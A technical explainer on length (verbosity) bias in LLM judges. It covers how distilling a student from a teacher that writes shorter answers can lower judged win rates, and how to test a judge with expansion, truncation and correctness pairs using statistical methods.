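# Length bias in LLM judges and in distillation from teachers that write shorter answers

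## Judges, teachers and the length of answers

Language models now do much of the grading of other language models. A researcher gives a model a question and two candidate answers and asks which answer is better. A model used this way is called a judge, or an "LLM-as-a-judge". Many judges show length bias, also called verbosity bias, which means they tend to pick the longer of two equally good answers.

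This bias especially matters in distillation, where developers train one model, the student, with guidance from another, the teacher. Students tend to pick up their teachers' habits, including answer length. If the teacher writes briefly, the student's answers will probably get shorter, and a judge that compares them with the longer answers the model gave before training may score them lower. The judge's score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the student got worse.

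### From verdicts to a win rate

Much of the standard procedure comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 and other models judge chat assistants on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Their prompt for pairwise judging contains the user's question and the two answers, labelled A and B. In it, they instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then finish with a letter for A, B or a tie. They also instruct the judge not to let length influence the verdict, which is not easy to do while rewarding detail.

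A judge can also score one answer at a time. That scales better, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift more when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is the natural choice when there are only two models to compare and they are closely related. Several papers note that developers also train models on pairwise verdicts, so a judge's bias can end up in the models it helps to train. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), for example, lists learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging.

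LLM judges can prefer the answer in a given position whatever its content, which is called position bias. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%. The cautious remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins twice, and treat inconsistent verdicts as ties. Assigning the order at random requires only one comparison per pair, and the effect should even out over many prompts.

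The win rate turns these verdicts into one number. It is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to the other's, with a tie counted as half:

$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

Counting each tie as half a win, a student that wins on 35 prompts out of 100, ties on 20 and loses on 45 has a win rate of 45%. Some judges return a probability instead of a win, tie or loss. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses such a judge, built on GPT-4 Turbo, to compare each model with a fixed opponent on 805 instructions. The paper defines the win rate as $100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x[f(z_m, z_b, x)]$, where $x$ is an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two models' answers, and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. Swapping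 the models turns a win rate of 45% into 55%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

Any such win rate is subject to sampling error. PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the documentation of the benchmark's software, gives standard errors of 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points for the models on its short leaderboard (excluding the reference model), so a result of 48% on a set of that size is weak evidence of any difference. A win rate based on verdicts that only name a winner also ignores the margin, so a student that loses narrowly on most prompts gets the same score as one that loses those prompts badly. When two models' answers are nearly equal in quality, even a slight preference for length could decide a large share of the verdicts.

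### Why judges displaced human raters

The obvious reason to use an LLM judge is that it is cheaper and faster than people. According to PyPI, 1,000 comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and took about 10.2 hours. One of AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judges made the same number of comparisons for $13.60 in about 24 minutes. These prices are old, but they show why a team that wants to test a new version of its model every few days would use a judge.

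LLM judges are cheap, and their verdicts often match human ones. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study with 288 online participants in which a judge of argument quality matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed 56.0% of the time. These last two figures are not strictly comparable, since a majority vote varies less than one person's opinion.

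These numbers are weak evidence that judges are unbiased about length, because human raters like long answers too. In AlpacaEval's data, always picking the longer answer agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the GPT-4 judge. Agreement also depends on how different the models are. Zheng and colleagues found that it rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, and a student and the model it started from will often be closely matched. According to the literature reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), agreement also varies with the task and the human raters' expertise. The paper also cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

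### Two ways for a teacher to train a student

Distillation can move a large model's abilities into a smaller one, combine several specialists in one model, or teach a model behaviour that at first required extra context in the prompt (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). The teacher need not be larger than the student, and may be another version of the same model.

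In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on teacher outputs, the teacher writes answers to a collection of prompts, and the student learns to predict that text token by token. (A token is a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which language models read and write.) For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probability for the next token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the teacher's answer before it. The developer needs nothing from the teacher except its text, so the method works even with a commercial model behind an interface. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, call this black-box distillation.

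The drawback is that the student trains only on the teacher's answers. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a point its training did not cover, and it can make further errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this with learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a novice gets stuck. It also cites an earlier finding that a student can imitate a teacher's style and confidence without acquiring its factual accuracy.

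On-policy distillation starts from the student's own writing. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher, without writing an answer of its own, scores the student's tokens. In the simplest version the score for each token is

$$r_t = \log \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y$ is now the student's answer and $q$ is the teacher's probability. If the teacher finds a token likelier than the student does, the score is positive and training makes that token more probable; if the teacher finds it less likely, training suppresses it. Then the student writes new answers and the cycle repeats. In the chess comparison, this is a coach who grades each of the novice's own moves. The developer now needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

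On-policy distillation has become popular because it can achieve good results with little computation. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the Qwen3 developers, who began with a student that had been through SFT and scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised the same student's score to 74.4% using 1,800 hours.

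The scoring formula, as well as the teacher's style, can make a student's answers shorter. Gu and colleagues found that adding up the scores over the rest of an answer favoured short answers so strongly that the student produced empty ones, and they had to normalise for length.

### The baseline and the length gap

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline. In a distillation experiment, the baseline is usually the student before distillation, not the teacher, because that comparison shows what the training changed. A model's answers can differ in length from both the baseline's and the teacher's.

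The length gap is the average difference in length between two models' answers to the same prompts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\operatorname{len}(\text{student's answer to } x_i) - \operatorname{len}(\text{baseline's answer to } x_i)\right]$$

A negative gap means the student writes less. The same calculation can compare the teacher with the baseline, and that gap gives early warning of how distillation may change the length of the student's answers.

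Such gaps can be large. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a report on training software from an open-source AI group, the baseline averaged 18,675 tokens per response on mathematics problems. The teacher, the same model after reinforcement learning to solve the problems more briefly, averaged 6,248. After on-policy distillation, the student's responses in training fell mostly to between 5,500 and 6,700 tokens, yet its score on held-out problems rose from 0.8457 to 0.8945. The experiment shows that a student can write far less without losing accuracy. But it covers one model and one kind of task, and LMSYS chose the teacher because it was both brief and accurate, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Mathematics answers can also be checked directly, whereas for open-ended questions the evaluator often has only a judge.

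### What counts as length

Researchers measure answer length in different units. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses characters, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) uses words, and Arena, the publisher of the Chatbot Arena rankings, uses tokens when it adjusts those rankings for style. Characters and words have the advantage of not depending on the model, whereas different models' tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic says that the updated tokenizer of its Claude Opus 4.7 can turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the upper end, a text of 300 tokens would become one of 405 with no change in wording.

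The sensible approach is to run one tokenizer over every model's text, as *TRACE* (2026) does for the reasoning of several models. When usage data were missing, *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimated one token per four characters, which is usable but crude.

The *TRACE* figures also show that the unit of length can change which model counts as wordier. In one experiment, QwQ-32B averaged more tokens than DeepSeek-R1 (5,199 against 3,903), but its text had far fewer sentences (40 against 197). DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 2,773 tokens in a different experiment, so a comparison of two models' lengths needs the same prompts for both.

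A difference in average length also doesn't show how often one model writes the longer text. In the *Metacognition* paper, one model's texts averaged 10,367 characters and the other's 9,767, but the first model wrote the longer text in only 53% of pairs. A judge that always chose the longer text would have given it a win rate of about 53%, despite the 600-character gap in the averages. Recording the length difference for each prompt, as well as the mean, is therefore useful.

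Many models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer. Suppose a student cuts its trace from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 and leaves its final answer at 300. Its total output falls by 43%, but a judge that reads only final answers sees no change in length. Length bias depends on the text that the judge reads, so the trace counts only if the judge sees it. The trace always counts when the question is about cost or about reasoning that the student may have lost. A single total for the trace and the answer doesn't show which of them shrank.

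### An invented case

In a common situation, illustrated here with invented numbers, a team starts with a baseline model whose answers average 400 tokens. The team distils it from a teacher whose answers average 250 tokens, and the resulting student averages 300. All three counts use the same tokenizer and exclude the reasoning trace. A judge then compares the student with the baseline on several hundred open-ended prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, and the student's win rate is 44%.

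There are three possible causes:

1. The judge favours length. The student's answers are as good as the baseline's, and the missing 100 tokens were restatements of the question, repeated points and polite closing offers.
2. The student's answers omit useful content. Asked how to reset a router, the baseline warned that a factory reset erases the password. The student gives the same steps without the warning, although it would supply the warning if asked.
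3. The student became less capable. It gets the steps wrong, or no longer knows that the password will go, and a request for a longer answer would not help.

More than one of these causes may affect the same student, and separating them takes more comparisons than a single win rate provides. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with answers the same model gave when prompted to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. A loss of capability can't explain the low figure, because the model had not changed. But the concise answers may have left out things a reader would want, so the results don't show that the judge's preference for length caused the whole difference.

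The team's next step depends on why the student's win rate is low. If the judge favors longer answers, the student may be fine, and retraining it to write more would only add padding. If the student leaves out useful content, the team has to look at what training on the teacher's short answers led it to omit, and a length correction that raises the win rate to 50% would hide the problem. If the student has lost ability, making its answers longer will not restore it.

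## Testing a judge with paired comparisons

A team can test whether its judge favours longer answers by giving it pairs of answers whose relative quality the team already knows. The test requires a few hundred pairs, two judge calls per pair, and some hours of careful reading.

### Writing the pairs

Most of the test uses expansion pairs, each made of an answer and a longer version that adds words but no useful content. Another language model can write the longer version. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen answers, with instructions not to include anything beyond the scope of the original. In one example, the original answer solves a dot-product problem in a few short sentences, multiplying and adding to reach 11. The longer version takes the same steps in a chatty voice and adds that a negative times a negative is always positive. A beginner might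 find that remark useful, so even this pair doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length.

The length ratio between the expanded and original answers should be close to the ratio in the comparison the team cares about. In the invented case above, the baseline's answers were a third longer than the student's (400 tokens against 300). A judge might ignore a difference of that size but favour an answer three times as long, or it might favour mild padding but penalise heavy padding. Including several length ratios guards against both possibilities.

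Formatting also has to stay the same. *Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, found that four of five judges clearly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. If the expansions add bullet points, a preference for bullet points will look like a preference for length in the results.

People then need to check the expansions by hand, because a model that rewrites an answer may drop a warning or introduce a mistake. For each pair, they can list every fact, step, example and caveat in the longer answer and look for each one in the shorter answer, then do the same in the other direction. They need to fix or remove any pair that fails either check. Some expansions come out shorter than the original, and a word count will catch these.

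Readers can be careless too, and random ordering helps to expose them. When Soumik asked volunteers to compare differently formatted versions of the same answers, one chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order of the versions varied, those choices split 14 to 16 between the two styles, as random clicking would, and Soumik excluded that volunteer.

A truncation pair contains a complete answer and a shortened version of it, so the longer one is better. Soumik made these pairs by cutting long answers at sentence boundaries to about 40% of their length. The cut has to remove something a reader needs. If it removes only a polite closing offer, the result is an expansion pair with the wrong label. Truncation pairs reveal judges that prefer the shorter answer even when it omits needed content, as well as judges that can't recognise an incomplete answer.

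Neither kind of pair shows whether a judge would choose length over correctness, because in both the longer answer is at least as good as the shorter one. The team also needs pairs in which a short correct answer is set against a long wrong one. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built such pairs for judges that read images as well as text. They collected many answers to each question from four models, some with brief reasoning and some with long reasoning, and checked the final answers against the answer key. They could then pair a brief correct answer with a long wrong one, and a long correct answer with a brief wrong one. The second kind of pair is needed because a judge that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair of the first kind right.

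Chen and colleagues also included a harder variant. When none of their models had produced correct reasoning for a question, they paired the bare correct answer ("Final Answer: X") with a long, persuasive wrong solution. Of the 3,712 pairs in their benchmark, 1,610 test length in one of these ways. The bare-answer pairs are hard to interpret, though. If strong models all failed the question, the judge may not know the answer either, and trusting a worked solution over an unexplained assertion is not obviously a mistake. Questions that the judge can answer by itself are more informative for measuring length bias.

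Ye and colleagues used a related design on 500 mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one to each question, and the researchers lengthened the weaker one. If the judge then switches to the weaker answer, padding has outweighed a difference in quality, which is a more serious failure than using length to break a tie. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also inserted known biases into answers in a controlled way, but extended the method to a taxonomy of judge biases.

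### Collecting the verdicts

The usual safeguard against position bias is to run each pair in both orders and count disagreements as ties, and it is especially important for expansion pairs. A different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, which studied position bias in 15 LLM judges, found that the bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. The answers in an expansion pair are almost equal in quality, so their position can easily decide the verdict.

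The judge picks slot A or B, so the team has to look up which answer was in that slot to record whether the judge preferred the longer or the shorter one. This is easy to get wrong. If a script treats slot A as always holding the longer answer, it will mislabel the verdict for every pair where the longer answer was in slot B.

It helps to record ties the judge declared separately from those caused by disagreement between the two orders. Sixty declared ties suggest that the judge recognises equal answers, while sixty order-dependent ties suggest that it is choosing by position. The five judges in Soumik's data had almost no preference for either slot when given two identical answers, but requiring agreement across both orders on 400 pairs from MT-Bench raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points. Identical answers may be too weak a test of position bias because they are easy to call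 a tie.

Some disagreement is noise, since a judge can change its verdict when given the same prompt again. Ye and colleagues measured this by repeating each comparison unchanged. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same on this repeat, and their robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the lengthening. A robustness rate of 0.90 would be worrying only if the consistency rate were much higher, such as 0.99. Neither rate shows whether the changed verdicts went to the longer answer.

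### Two measures of length bias

For expansion pairs, the natural measure is a signed score:

$$b = P(\text{prefers longer}) - P(\text{prefers shorter})$$

Both probabilities are calculated over all pairs, including ties. The score is +1 for a judge that always chooses the longer answer, −1 for one that always chooses the shorter, and 0 for one that chooses each equally often. A judge that calls every pair a tie also scores 0.

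Since a tie counts as half a win, a score of $b$ means that the longer answers' win rate on expansion pairs is $50 + 50b$ percent and the shorter answers' is $50 - 50b$ percent. A judge with $b = +0.12$ would give the shorter answers a win rate of 44%, which is the student's result in the invented case. So a fairly small bias could produce the student's whole shortfall, if it is as strong for the student's answers as for the test pairs. This doesn't show that bias did cause the shortfall, because the student may also have left out useful content.

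The second measure applies where the team knows which answer is better. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as

$$\text{accuracy when the better answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when the better answer is shorter}$$

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer in 90 of 100 pairs where the correct answer is longer, and in 70 of 100 pairs where it is shorter. The difference is +0.20, with a 95% interval of about +0.09 to +0.31. A judge that is right 70% of the time in both groups may be a poor judge, but its difference is zero, so length bias doesn't explain its errors.

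The signed score and the accuracy difference are equal when the two groups have the same number of pairs and there are no ties. In this example, the judge chose the longer answer 90 times in the first group and 30 times in the second. That makes 120 choices for the longer answer and 80 for the shorter one, so $b = 40/200 = +0.20$. When the groups are unequal, the signed score also depends on how often the longer answer was better, so only the accuracy difference is a fair measure.

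Overall accuracy can completely hide the bias if most of the correct answers in a benchmark are the kind the judge already favors. Zou and colleagues found a similar problem with informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. In one of their benchmarks, people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers balanced the benchmark so that people preferred each kind of answer equally often, accuracy fell to around 55%. A team that builds its own test should therefore use as many short correct answers as long correct ones.

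The accuracy difference is an imperfect measure of length bias. The pairs with a short correct answer may be harder, in which case the judge will do worse on them even if it ignores length. Building both kinds of pair from the same questions reduces this problem. The labels may also be biased. Zou and colleagues used human preferences as the standard, but people like long answers too, so an answer key is safer where one exists. Even with an answer key, longer answers from real models tend to be more informative, and the accuracy difference alone can't show whether the judge preferred the length or the information. Expansion pairs can show this because their added words carry no information.

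### Interpreting the results

A good judge scores close to zero on expansion pairs, where the longer answer only adds padding, and nearly always prefers the complete answer in truncation pairs, where the shorter answer is missing content.

If the judge has a clearly positive score on expansion pairs, it favours length. Good results on truncation pairs are not evidence against this, because the longer answer is always correct in those pairs and a judge that always picked the longer text would get them all right. Pairs of a short correct answer and a long wrong one are more useful. If the judge gets those right, it probably uses length mainly to choose between answers of similar quality, which could still distort a comparison between a closely matched student and baseline.

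A negative score combined with high truncation accuracy means that the judge scores padded answers lower but still scores complete answers above truncated ones. Whether this is a fault depends on what counts as quality. A reader in a hurry may find the padded answer worse, and then the judge is right to score it lower. If the padded and original answers are equally good, the judge has a negative length bias and will overrate a student that writes shorter answers.

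A judge with a negative score and low truncation accuracy prefers short answers even when they omit something important. This result is the most dangerous for a team that distilled from a teacher with short answers, because the judge could reward the student for losing important content, and the higher win rate would look like an improvement.

When the expansion score is near zero but truncation accuracy is low, the judge probably can't tell the answers apart, so the score doesn't show that it is free of length bias. Many order-dependent ties would support that explanation. A positive score with low truncation accuracy is hard to explain, because the judge would have to prefer longer answers only when they are no better. The most likely cause is an error in the data, such as swapped labels or cuts that removed nothing of value.

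A score near zero can also be an average of opposite preferences. For example, a judge might favour long answers to factual questions and short answers to coding questions. Splitting the results by topic and by length ratio can reveal this, although each group then has fewer pairs and a wider margin of error.

### A worked example

Suppose a team runs 200 expansion pairs in both orders. The final verdict goes to the longer answer in 92 pairs and to the shorter answer in 48, and the other 60 are ties. (These numbers are invented.) The signed score is

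$$b = \frac{92 - 48}{200} = +0.22$$

To find the margin of error, give each pair a value of +1 if the longer answer won, −1 if the shorter one won, and 0 for a tie. The score $b$ is the average of these values. The average of their squares is the share of pairs that were not ties, here $140/200 = 0.70$, so the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 - 0.22^2}{200}} \approx 0.057$$

The 95% interval is $b \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$, or about +0.11 to +0.33. Zero is well outside it.

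A sign test reaches the same conclusion in another way. It drops the ties and works out how surprising a split of 92 to 48 would be if the judge had no preference:

$$z = \frac{92 - 48}{\sqrt{92 + 48}} \approx 3.7$$

A judge with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in 10,000 tests. The sign test is useful for detecting a bias, but it ignores ties, so it doesn't measure how much the bias matters. If the same 92 and 48 verdicts had come with 2,000 ties, $z$ would still be 3.7, but $b$ would be only +0.02.

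In this example the longer answers win 61% of the comparisons and the shorter ones win 39%, although their content is the same. Given this result, the student's 44% win rate would not be evidence of lower quality, at least if the difference in length between the student's answers and the baseline's is about the same as in the test pairs.

Both calculations treat the pairs as independent. If the team wrote four expansions for each of 50 questions, the judge may react the same way to all four expansions of a question, which would make the true margin of error wider than the calculated one. One remedy is to average the values for each question and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages.

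### Comparing two judges, or two prompts

To find out whether a different judge, or a new prompt for the same judge, has less length bias, the team should run it and the current judge on the same pairs. Then the difficulty of the pairs can't explain any difference in the results. The standard test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, the ones on which the two judges differ.

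Suppose the team rewrites the judge's prompt and repeats the 200 comparisons, and 70 verdicts now go to the longer answer instead of 92. On 37 pairs the judge chose the longer answer only with the old prompt, and on 15 pairs it did so only with the new one. The other 148 pairs carry no information about the change. With the usual correction for small samples, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|37 - 15| - 1)^2}{37 + 15} \approx 8.5$$

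Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and 8.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is weaker evidence from the same data. When there are few discordant pairs, an exact binomial test is preferable.

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no outcome for each pair. Here the outcome is whether the judge chose the longer answer. For pairs with correct labels, it would be whether the judge was right, and Soumik counts a tie as right only if the label is also a tie. Reducing three verdicts to two can hide some changes. If the new prompt moved 20 verdicts from the shorter answer to a tie, $b$ would rise by 0.10, but the number of verdicts for the longer answer would not change. To detect such a shift, the team can subtract one run's value (+1, 0 or −1) from the other's for each pair and test whether the average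 difference is zero.

### How many pairs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest bias that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a true score of $b$ at the 5% level, the approximate number is

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,(d - b^2)}{b^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs that don't end in a tie. With $d = 0.7$, as in the worked example, a bias of 0.20 takes about 130 pairs, a bias of 0.10 about 540 and a bias of 0.05 about 2,200. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the work. A score of 0.10 moves a win rate by five points, which is enough to turn an even result into an apparent loss, so a test with 50 pairs is too small for most purposes.

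Soumik estimates that when comparing two prompts, 400 pairs are enough to detect a change of about 4 to 5 percentage points in agreement with human labels, assuming 40 to 50 of the pairs are discordant. His own comparisons had between 35 and 95 discordant pairs, and at the upper end the smallest detectable change is nearer 7 points. Prompts whose verdicts differ more often therefore need more data to detect the same net change.

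### Soumik's test of five judges

Soumik tested five judges from four companies with expansion and truncation pairs. For the expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded one to each of 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as long. Another 25 truncation pairs each contained a complete answer and a cut version of it, averaging 485 and 182 words. The judges could answer A, B or tie. The results below come from a minimal prompt, with each pair shown in one order only.

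Soumik calculated the revised scores by checking which answer was actually longer. Three judges preferred the longer answer, and two slightly preferred the shorter one. The table also includes scores from an earlier version of the analysis.

| Judge | Revised score | Earlier score | Change | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | −0.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
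| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.76 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models have the classical length bias, while Claude and GPT-4o respond more to quality. The sample of 50 pairs is small for such a conclusion, because the 95% interval can be as wide as about ±0.28, depending on the number of ties. Taken at face value, the scores of Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly above zero. Gemini Flash's +0.24 is borderline, since its interval would exclude zero only if at least a fifth of the verdicts were ties. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net difference of two, so both may be noise. Both scores also turned positive when Soumik gave the judges more elaborate instructions.

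For the three judges with positive scores, high truncation accuracy can't show that the expansion results are about more than length, although Soumik argues in his abstract that it does. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score 1.00, and so would one that always chose slot A, because the complete answer was always there. The results are more useful for Claude and GPT-4o, where they are evidence that these judges don't prefer the shorter answer regardless of what it leaves out. But even 25 correct verdicts out of 25 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.86.

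Some of the expansions may also have changed the quality of the answer. When a piece of creative writing becomes almost three times as long, for example, a judge could reasonably like it more or less. Soumik ran the judges, which are models from 2024 and 2025, between April and June 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models.

### The sixteen reversed pairs

Soumik's paper contradicts itself about the direction of the bias. In the revised results, three judges prefer longer answers. But the list of main claims at the start of the results section still describes a preference for conciseness, with negative scores for all five judges. The earlier scores in the table match that claim.

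The likely cause is the order of the answers. The intended expansion was always in slot A. It was longer than the original in 34 of the 50 pairs but shorter in the other 16, where the longer answer was therefore in slot B. An analysis that counted every vote for A as a vote for the longer answer would get the sign wrong on those 16 pairs.

The numbers allow a check. Let $L_{34}$ be the number of verdicts for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter one in the 34 normal pairs, and let $L_{16}$ be the same difference in the 16 reversed pairs. Then

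$$b_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_{34} + L_{16}}{50} \qquad b_{\text{slot}} = \frac{L_{34} - L_{16}}{50}$$

Switching from slot scoring to length scoring therefore changes a judge's score by $2L_{16}/50$. Since $L_{16}$ can't exceed 16, the largest possible change is 0.64. Three of the five judges changed by exactly 0.64 and a fourth by 0.60. Four changes at or just below the limit would be a remarkable coincidence unless slot scoring had produced the earlier results.

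The match isn't perfect for the other prompts that Soumik tried. Some of those scores changed by up to 0.70, which a new scoring rule alone can't explain, so some verdicts or the count of reversed pairs must also have changed between the versions. Slot scoring is still by far the best explanation for the claim that all the judges prefer concise answers, and that claim should be disregarded.

The same arithmetic also raises a problem for the revised scores. If the verdicts under the minimal prompt stayed the same, Llama, Gemini Pro and Claude chose the longer answer in all 16 reversed pairs, and Gemini Flash did so in nearly all of them. In these pairs, the longer text is the original answer and the shorter one is a failed attempt to expand it. That attempt may well have lost something, so preferring the original could be good judgment rather than length bias.

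Without the 16 reversed pairs, the implied scores are +0.18 for Llama, +0.12 for Gemini Pro, −0.09 for Gemini Flash, −0.21 for GPT-4o and −0.65 for Claude. With only 34 pairs, the margin of error can reach ±0.34, so noise could explain every score except Claude's. Claude's −0.12 in the table would then combine a strong tendency to choose the original over a padded answer with 16 reversed pairs in which it always chose the original over the failed expansion. These scores are reconstructed and assume that the verdicts stayed the same. Soumik has released the judges' verdicts on each pair, so rescoring the 34 real expansions separately would settle the question.

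## How strongly judges favour longer answers, and why

Soumik's padded answers were too few to show how judges differ. Larger studies mostly use ordinary answers that happen to differ in length. People and judges compare the same pairs, and researchers measure how much more often the judges choose the longer answer than people do. This difference is not quite the same as a judge's length bias, because human raters may be biased too and a longer answer often contains more content.

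### Judges and people on the same pairs

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators in seven languages. Five models answered each of 243 instructions, which gave 2,205 usable pairs of answers. For each pair, a paid annotator chose one answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice in writing. Twelve LLM judges compared the same pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. With a tie counted as half, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, 4.7 percentage points more than the annotators' 60.2%.

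The judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, differed widely. The table shows each judge's excess in percentage points.

| Judge | All criteria and languages | Overall quality only | English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +10.2 | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +9.9 | +8.4 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +8.9 | +5.1 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | +6.5 | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
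| Llama 3.1-70B | +6.2 | +3.4 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | +2.5 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +3.2 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +1.8 | +0.7 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −5.9 | +5.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | −5.3 | +0.7 |

The low scores of the last three judges are misleading. These small models often failed to give a usable verdict, and the verdicts they did give depended strongly on the order of the answers. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 45.7% of comparisons. A judge that always chose by position would pick the longer answer exactly half the time, which would put it about 10 points below the annotators even though it ignored length. Without these three models, the average excess rises to 6.5 points.

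The excess also depends on how much the lengths differ. On overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths were within 25% of each other, and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. The invented student, with 300 tokens against the baseline's 400, is near the edge of the first group. If its answers were consistently about that much shorter, this result would give little reason to attribute a six-point shortfall to the judge. But the gap could average 100 tokens even if the baseline wrote twice as much on many prompts, and on those the excess could be large.

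Mikhailov and colleagues also looked at pairs that the annotator called a tie but the judge did not. The judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of these pairs overall, 79.4% in Spanish and 53.6% in Yoruba. A judge with no length preference would choose it about half the time, so this is good evidence that length, or something that comes with it, influences the judge's choice in close comparisons. The extra text may still have been useful, since only one annotator labelled each pair and may have missed a real difference.

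Across the separate criteria, the judges' excess preference for longer answers was smallest for relevance, at 1.4 points, and largest for naturalness, at 6.5. If judges chose longer answers only because those answers do more of what the user asked, the excess should have been largest for relevance. In English, annotators chose the longer answer 49.9% of the time when deciding which answer sounded more human, while the judges chose it about 64% of the time. One possible reason is that each judge gave its verdicts on all five criteria in a single reply, so a general preference for one answer could have spread to criteria where length should not matter.

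### Spoken answers

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *MTalk-Bench* on models that listen and reply in speech, measuring an answer's length by its duration. They had 1,602 human comparisons after removing low-quality responses, and also used three models as judges.

| Rater | Chose the longer answer | 95% interval | Longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% | +12.9 |
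| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% | +14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% | +4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% | +17.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overvalue long answers, and they contrast a bias of +17.3% with +12.9% for humans. However, the +17.3% is for Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone. The last column is the signed score from the previous section multiplied by 100, so the gap between two raters is twice the gap in how often they chose the longer answer. Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer answer only 2.1 percentage points more often than the human raters did, and the intervals overlap. Gemini chose it about 4.5 points less often than they did, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

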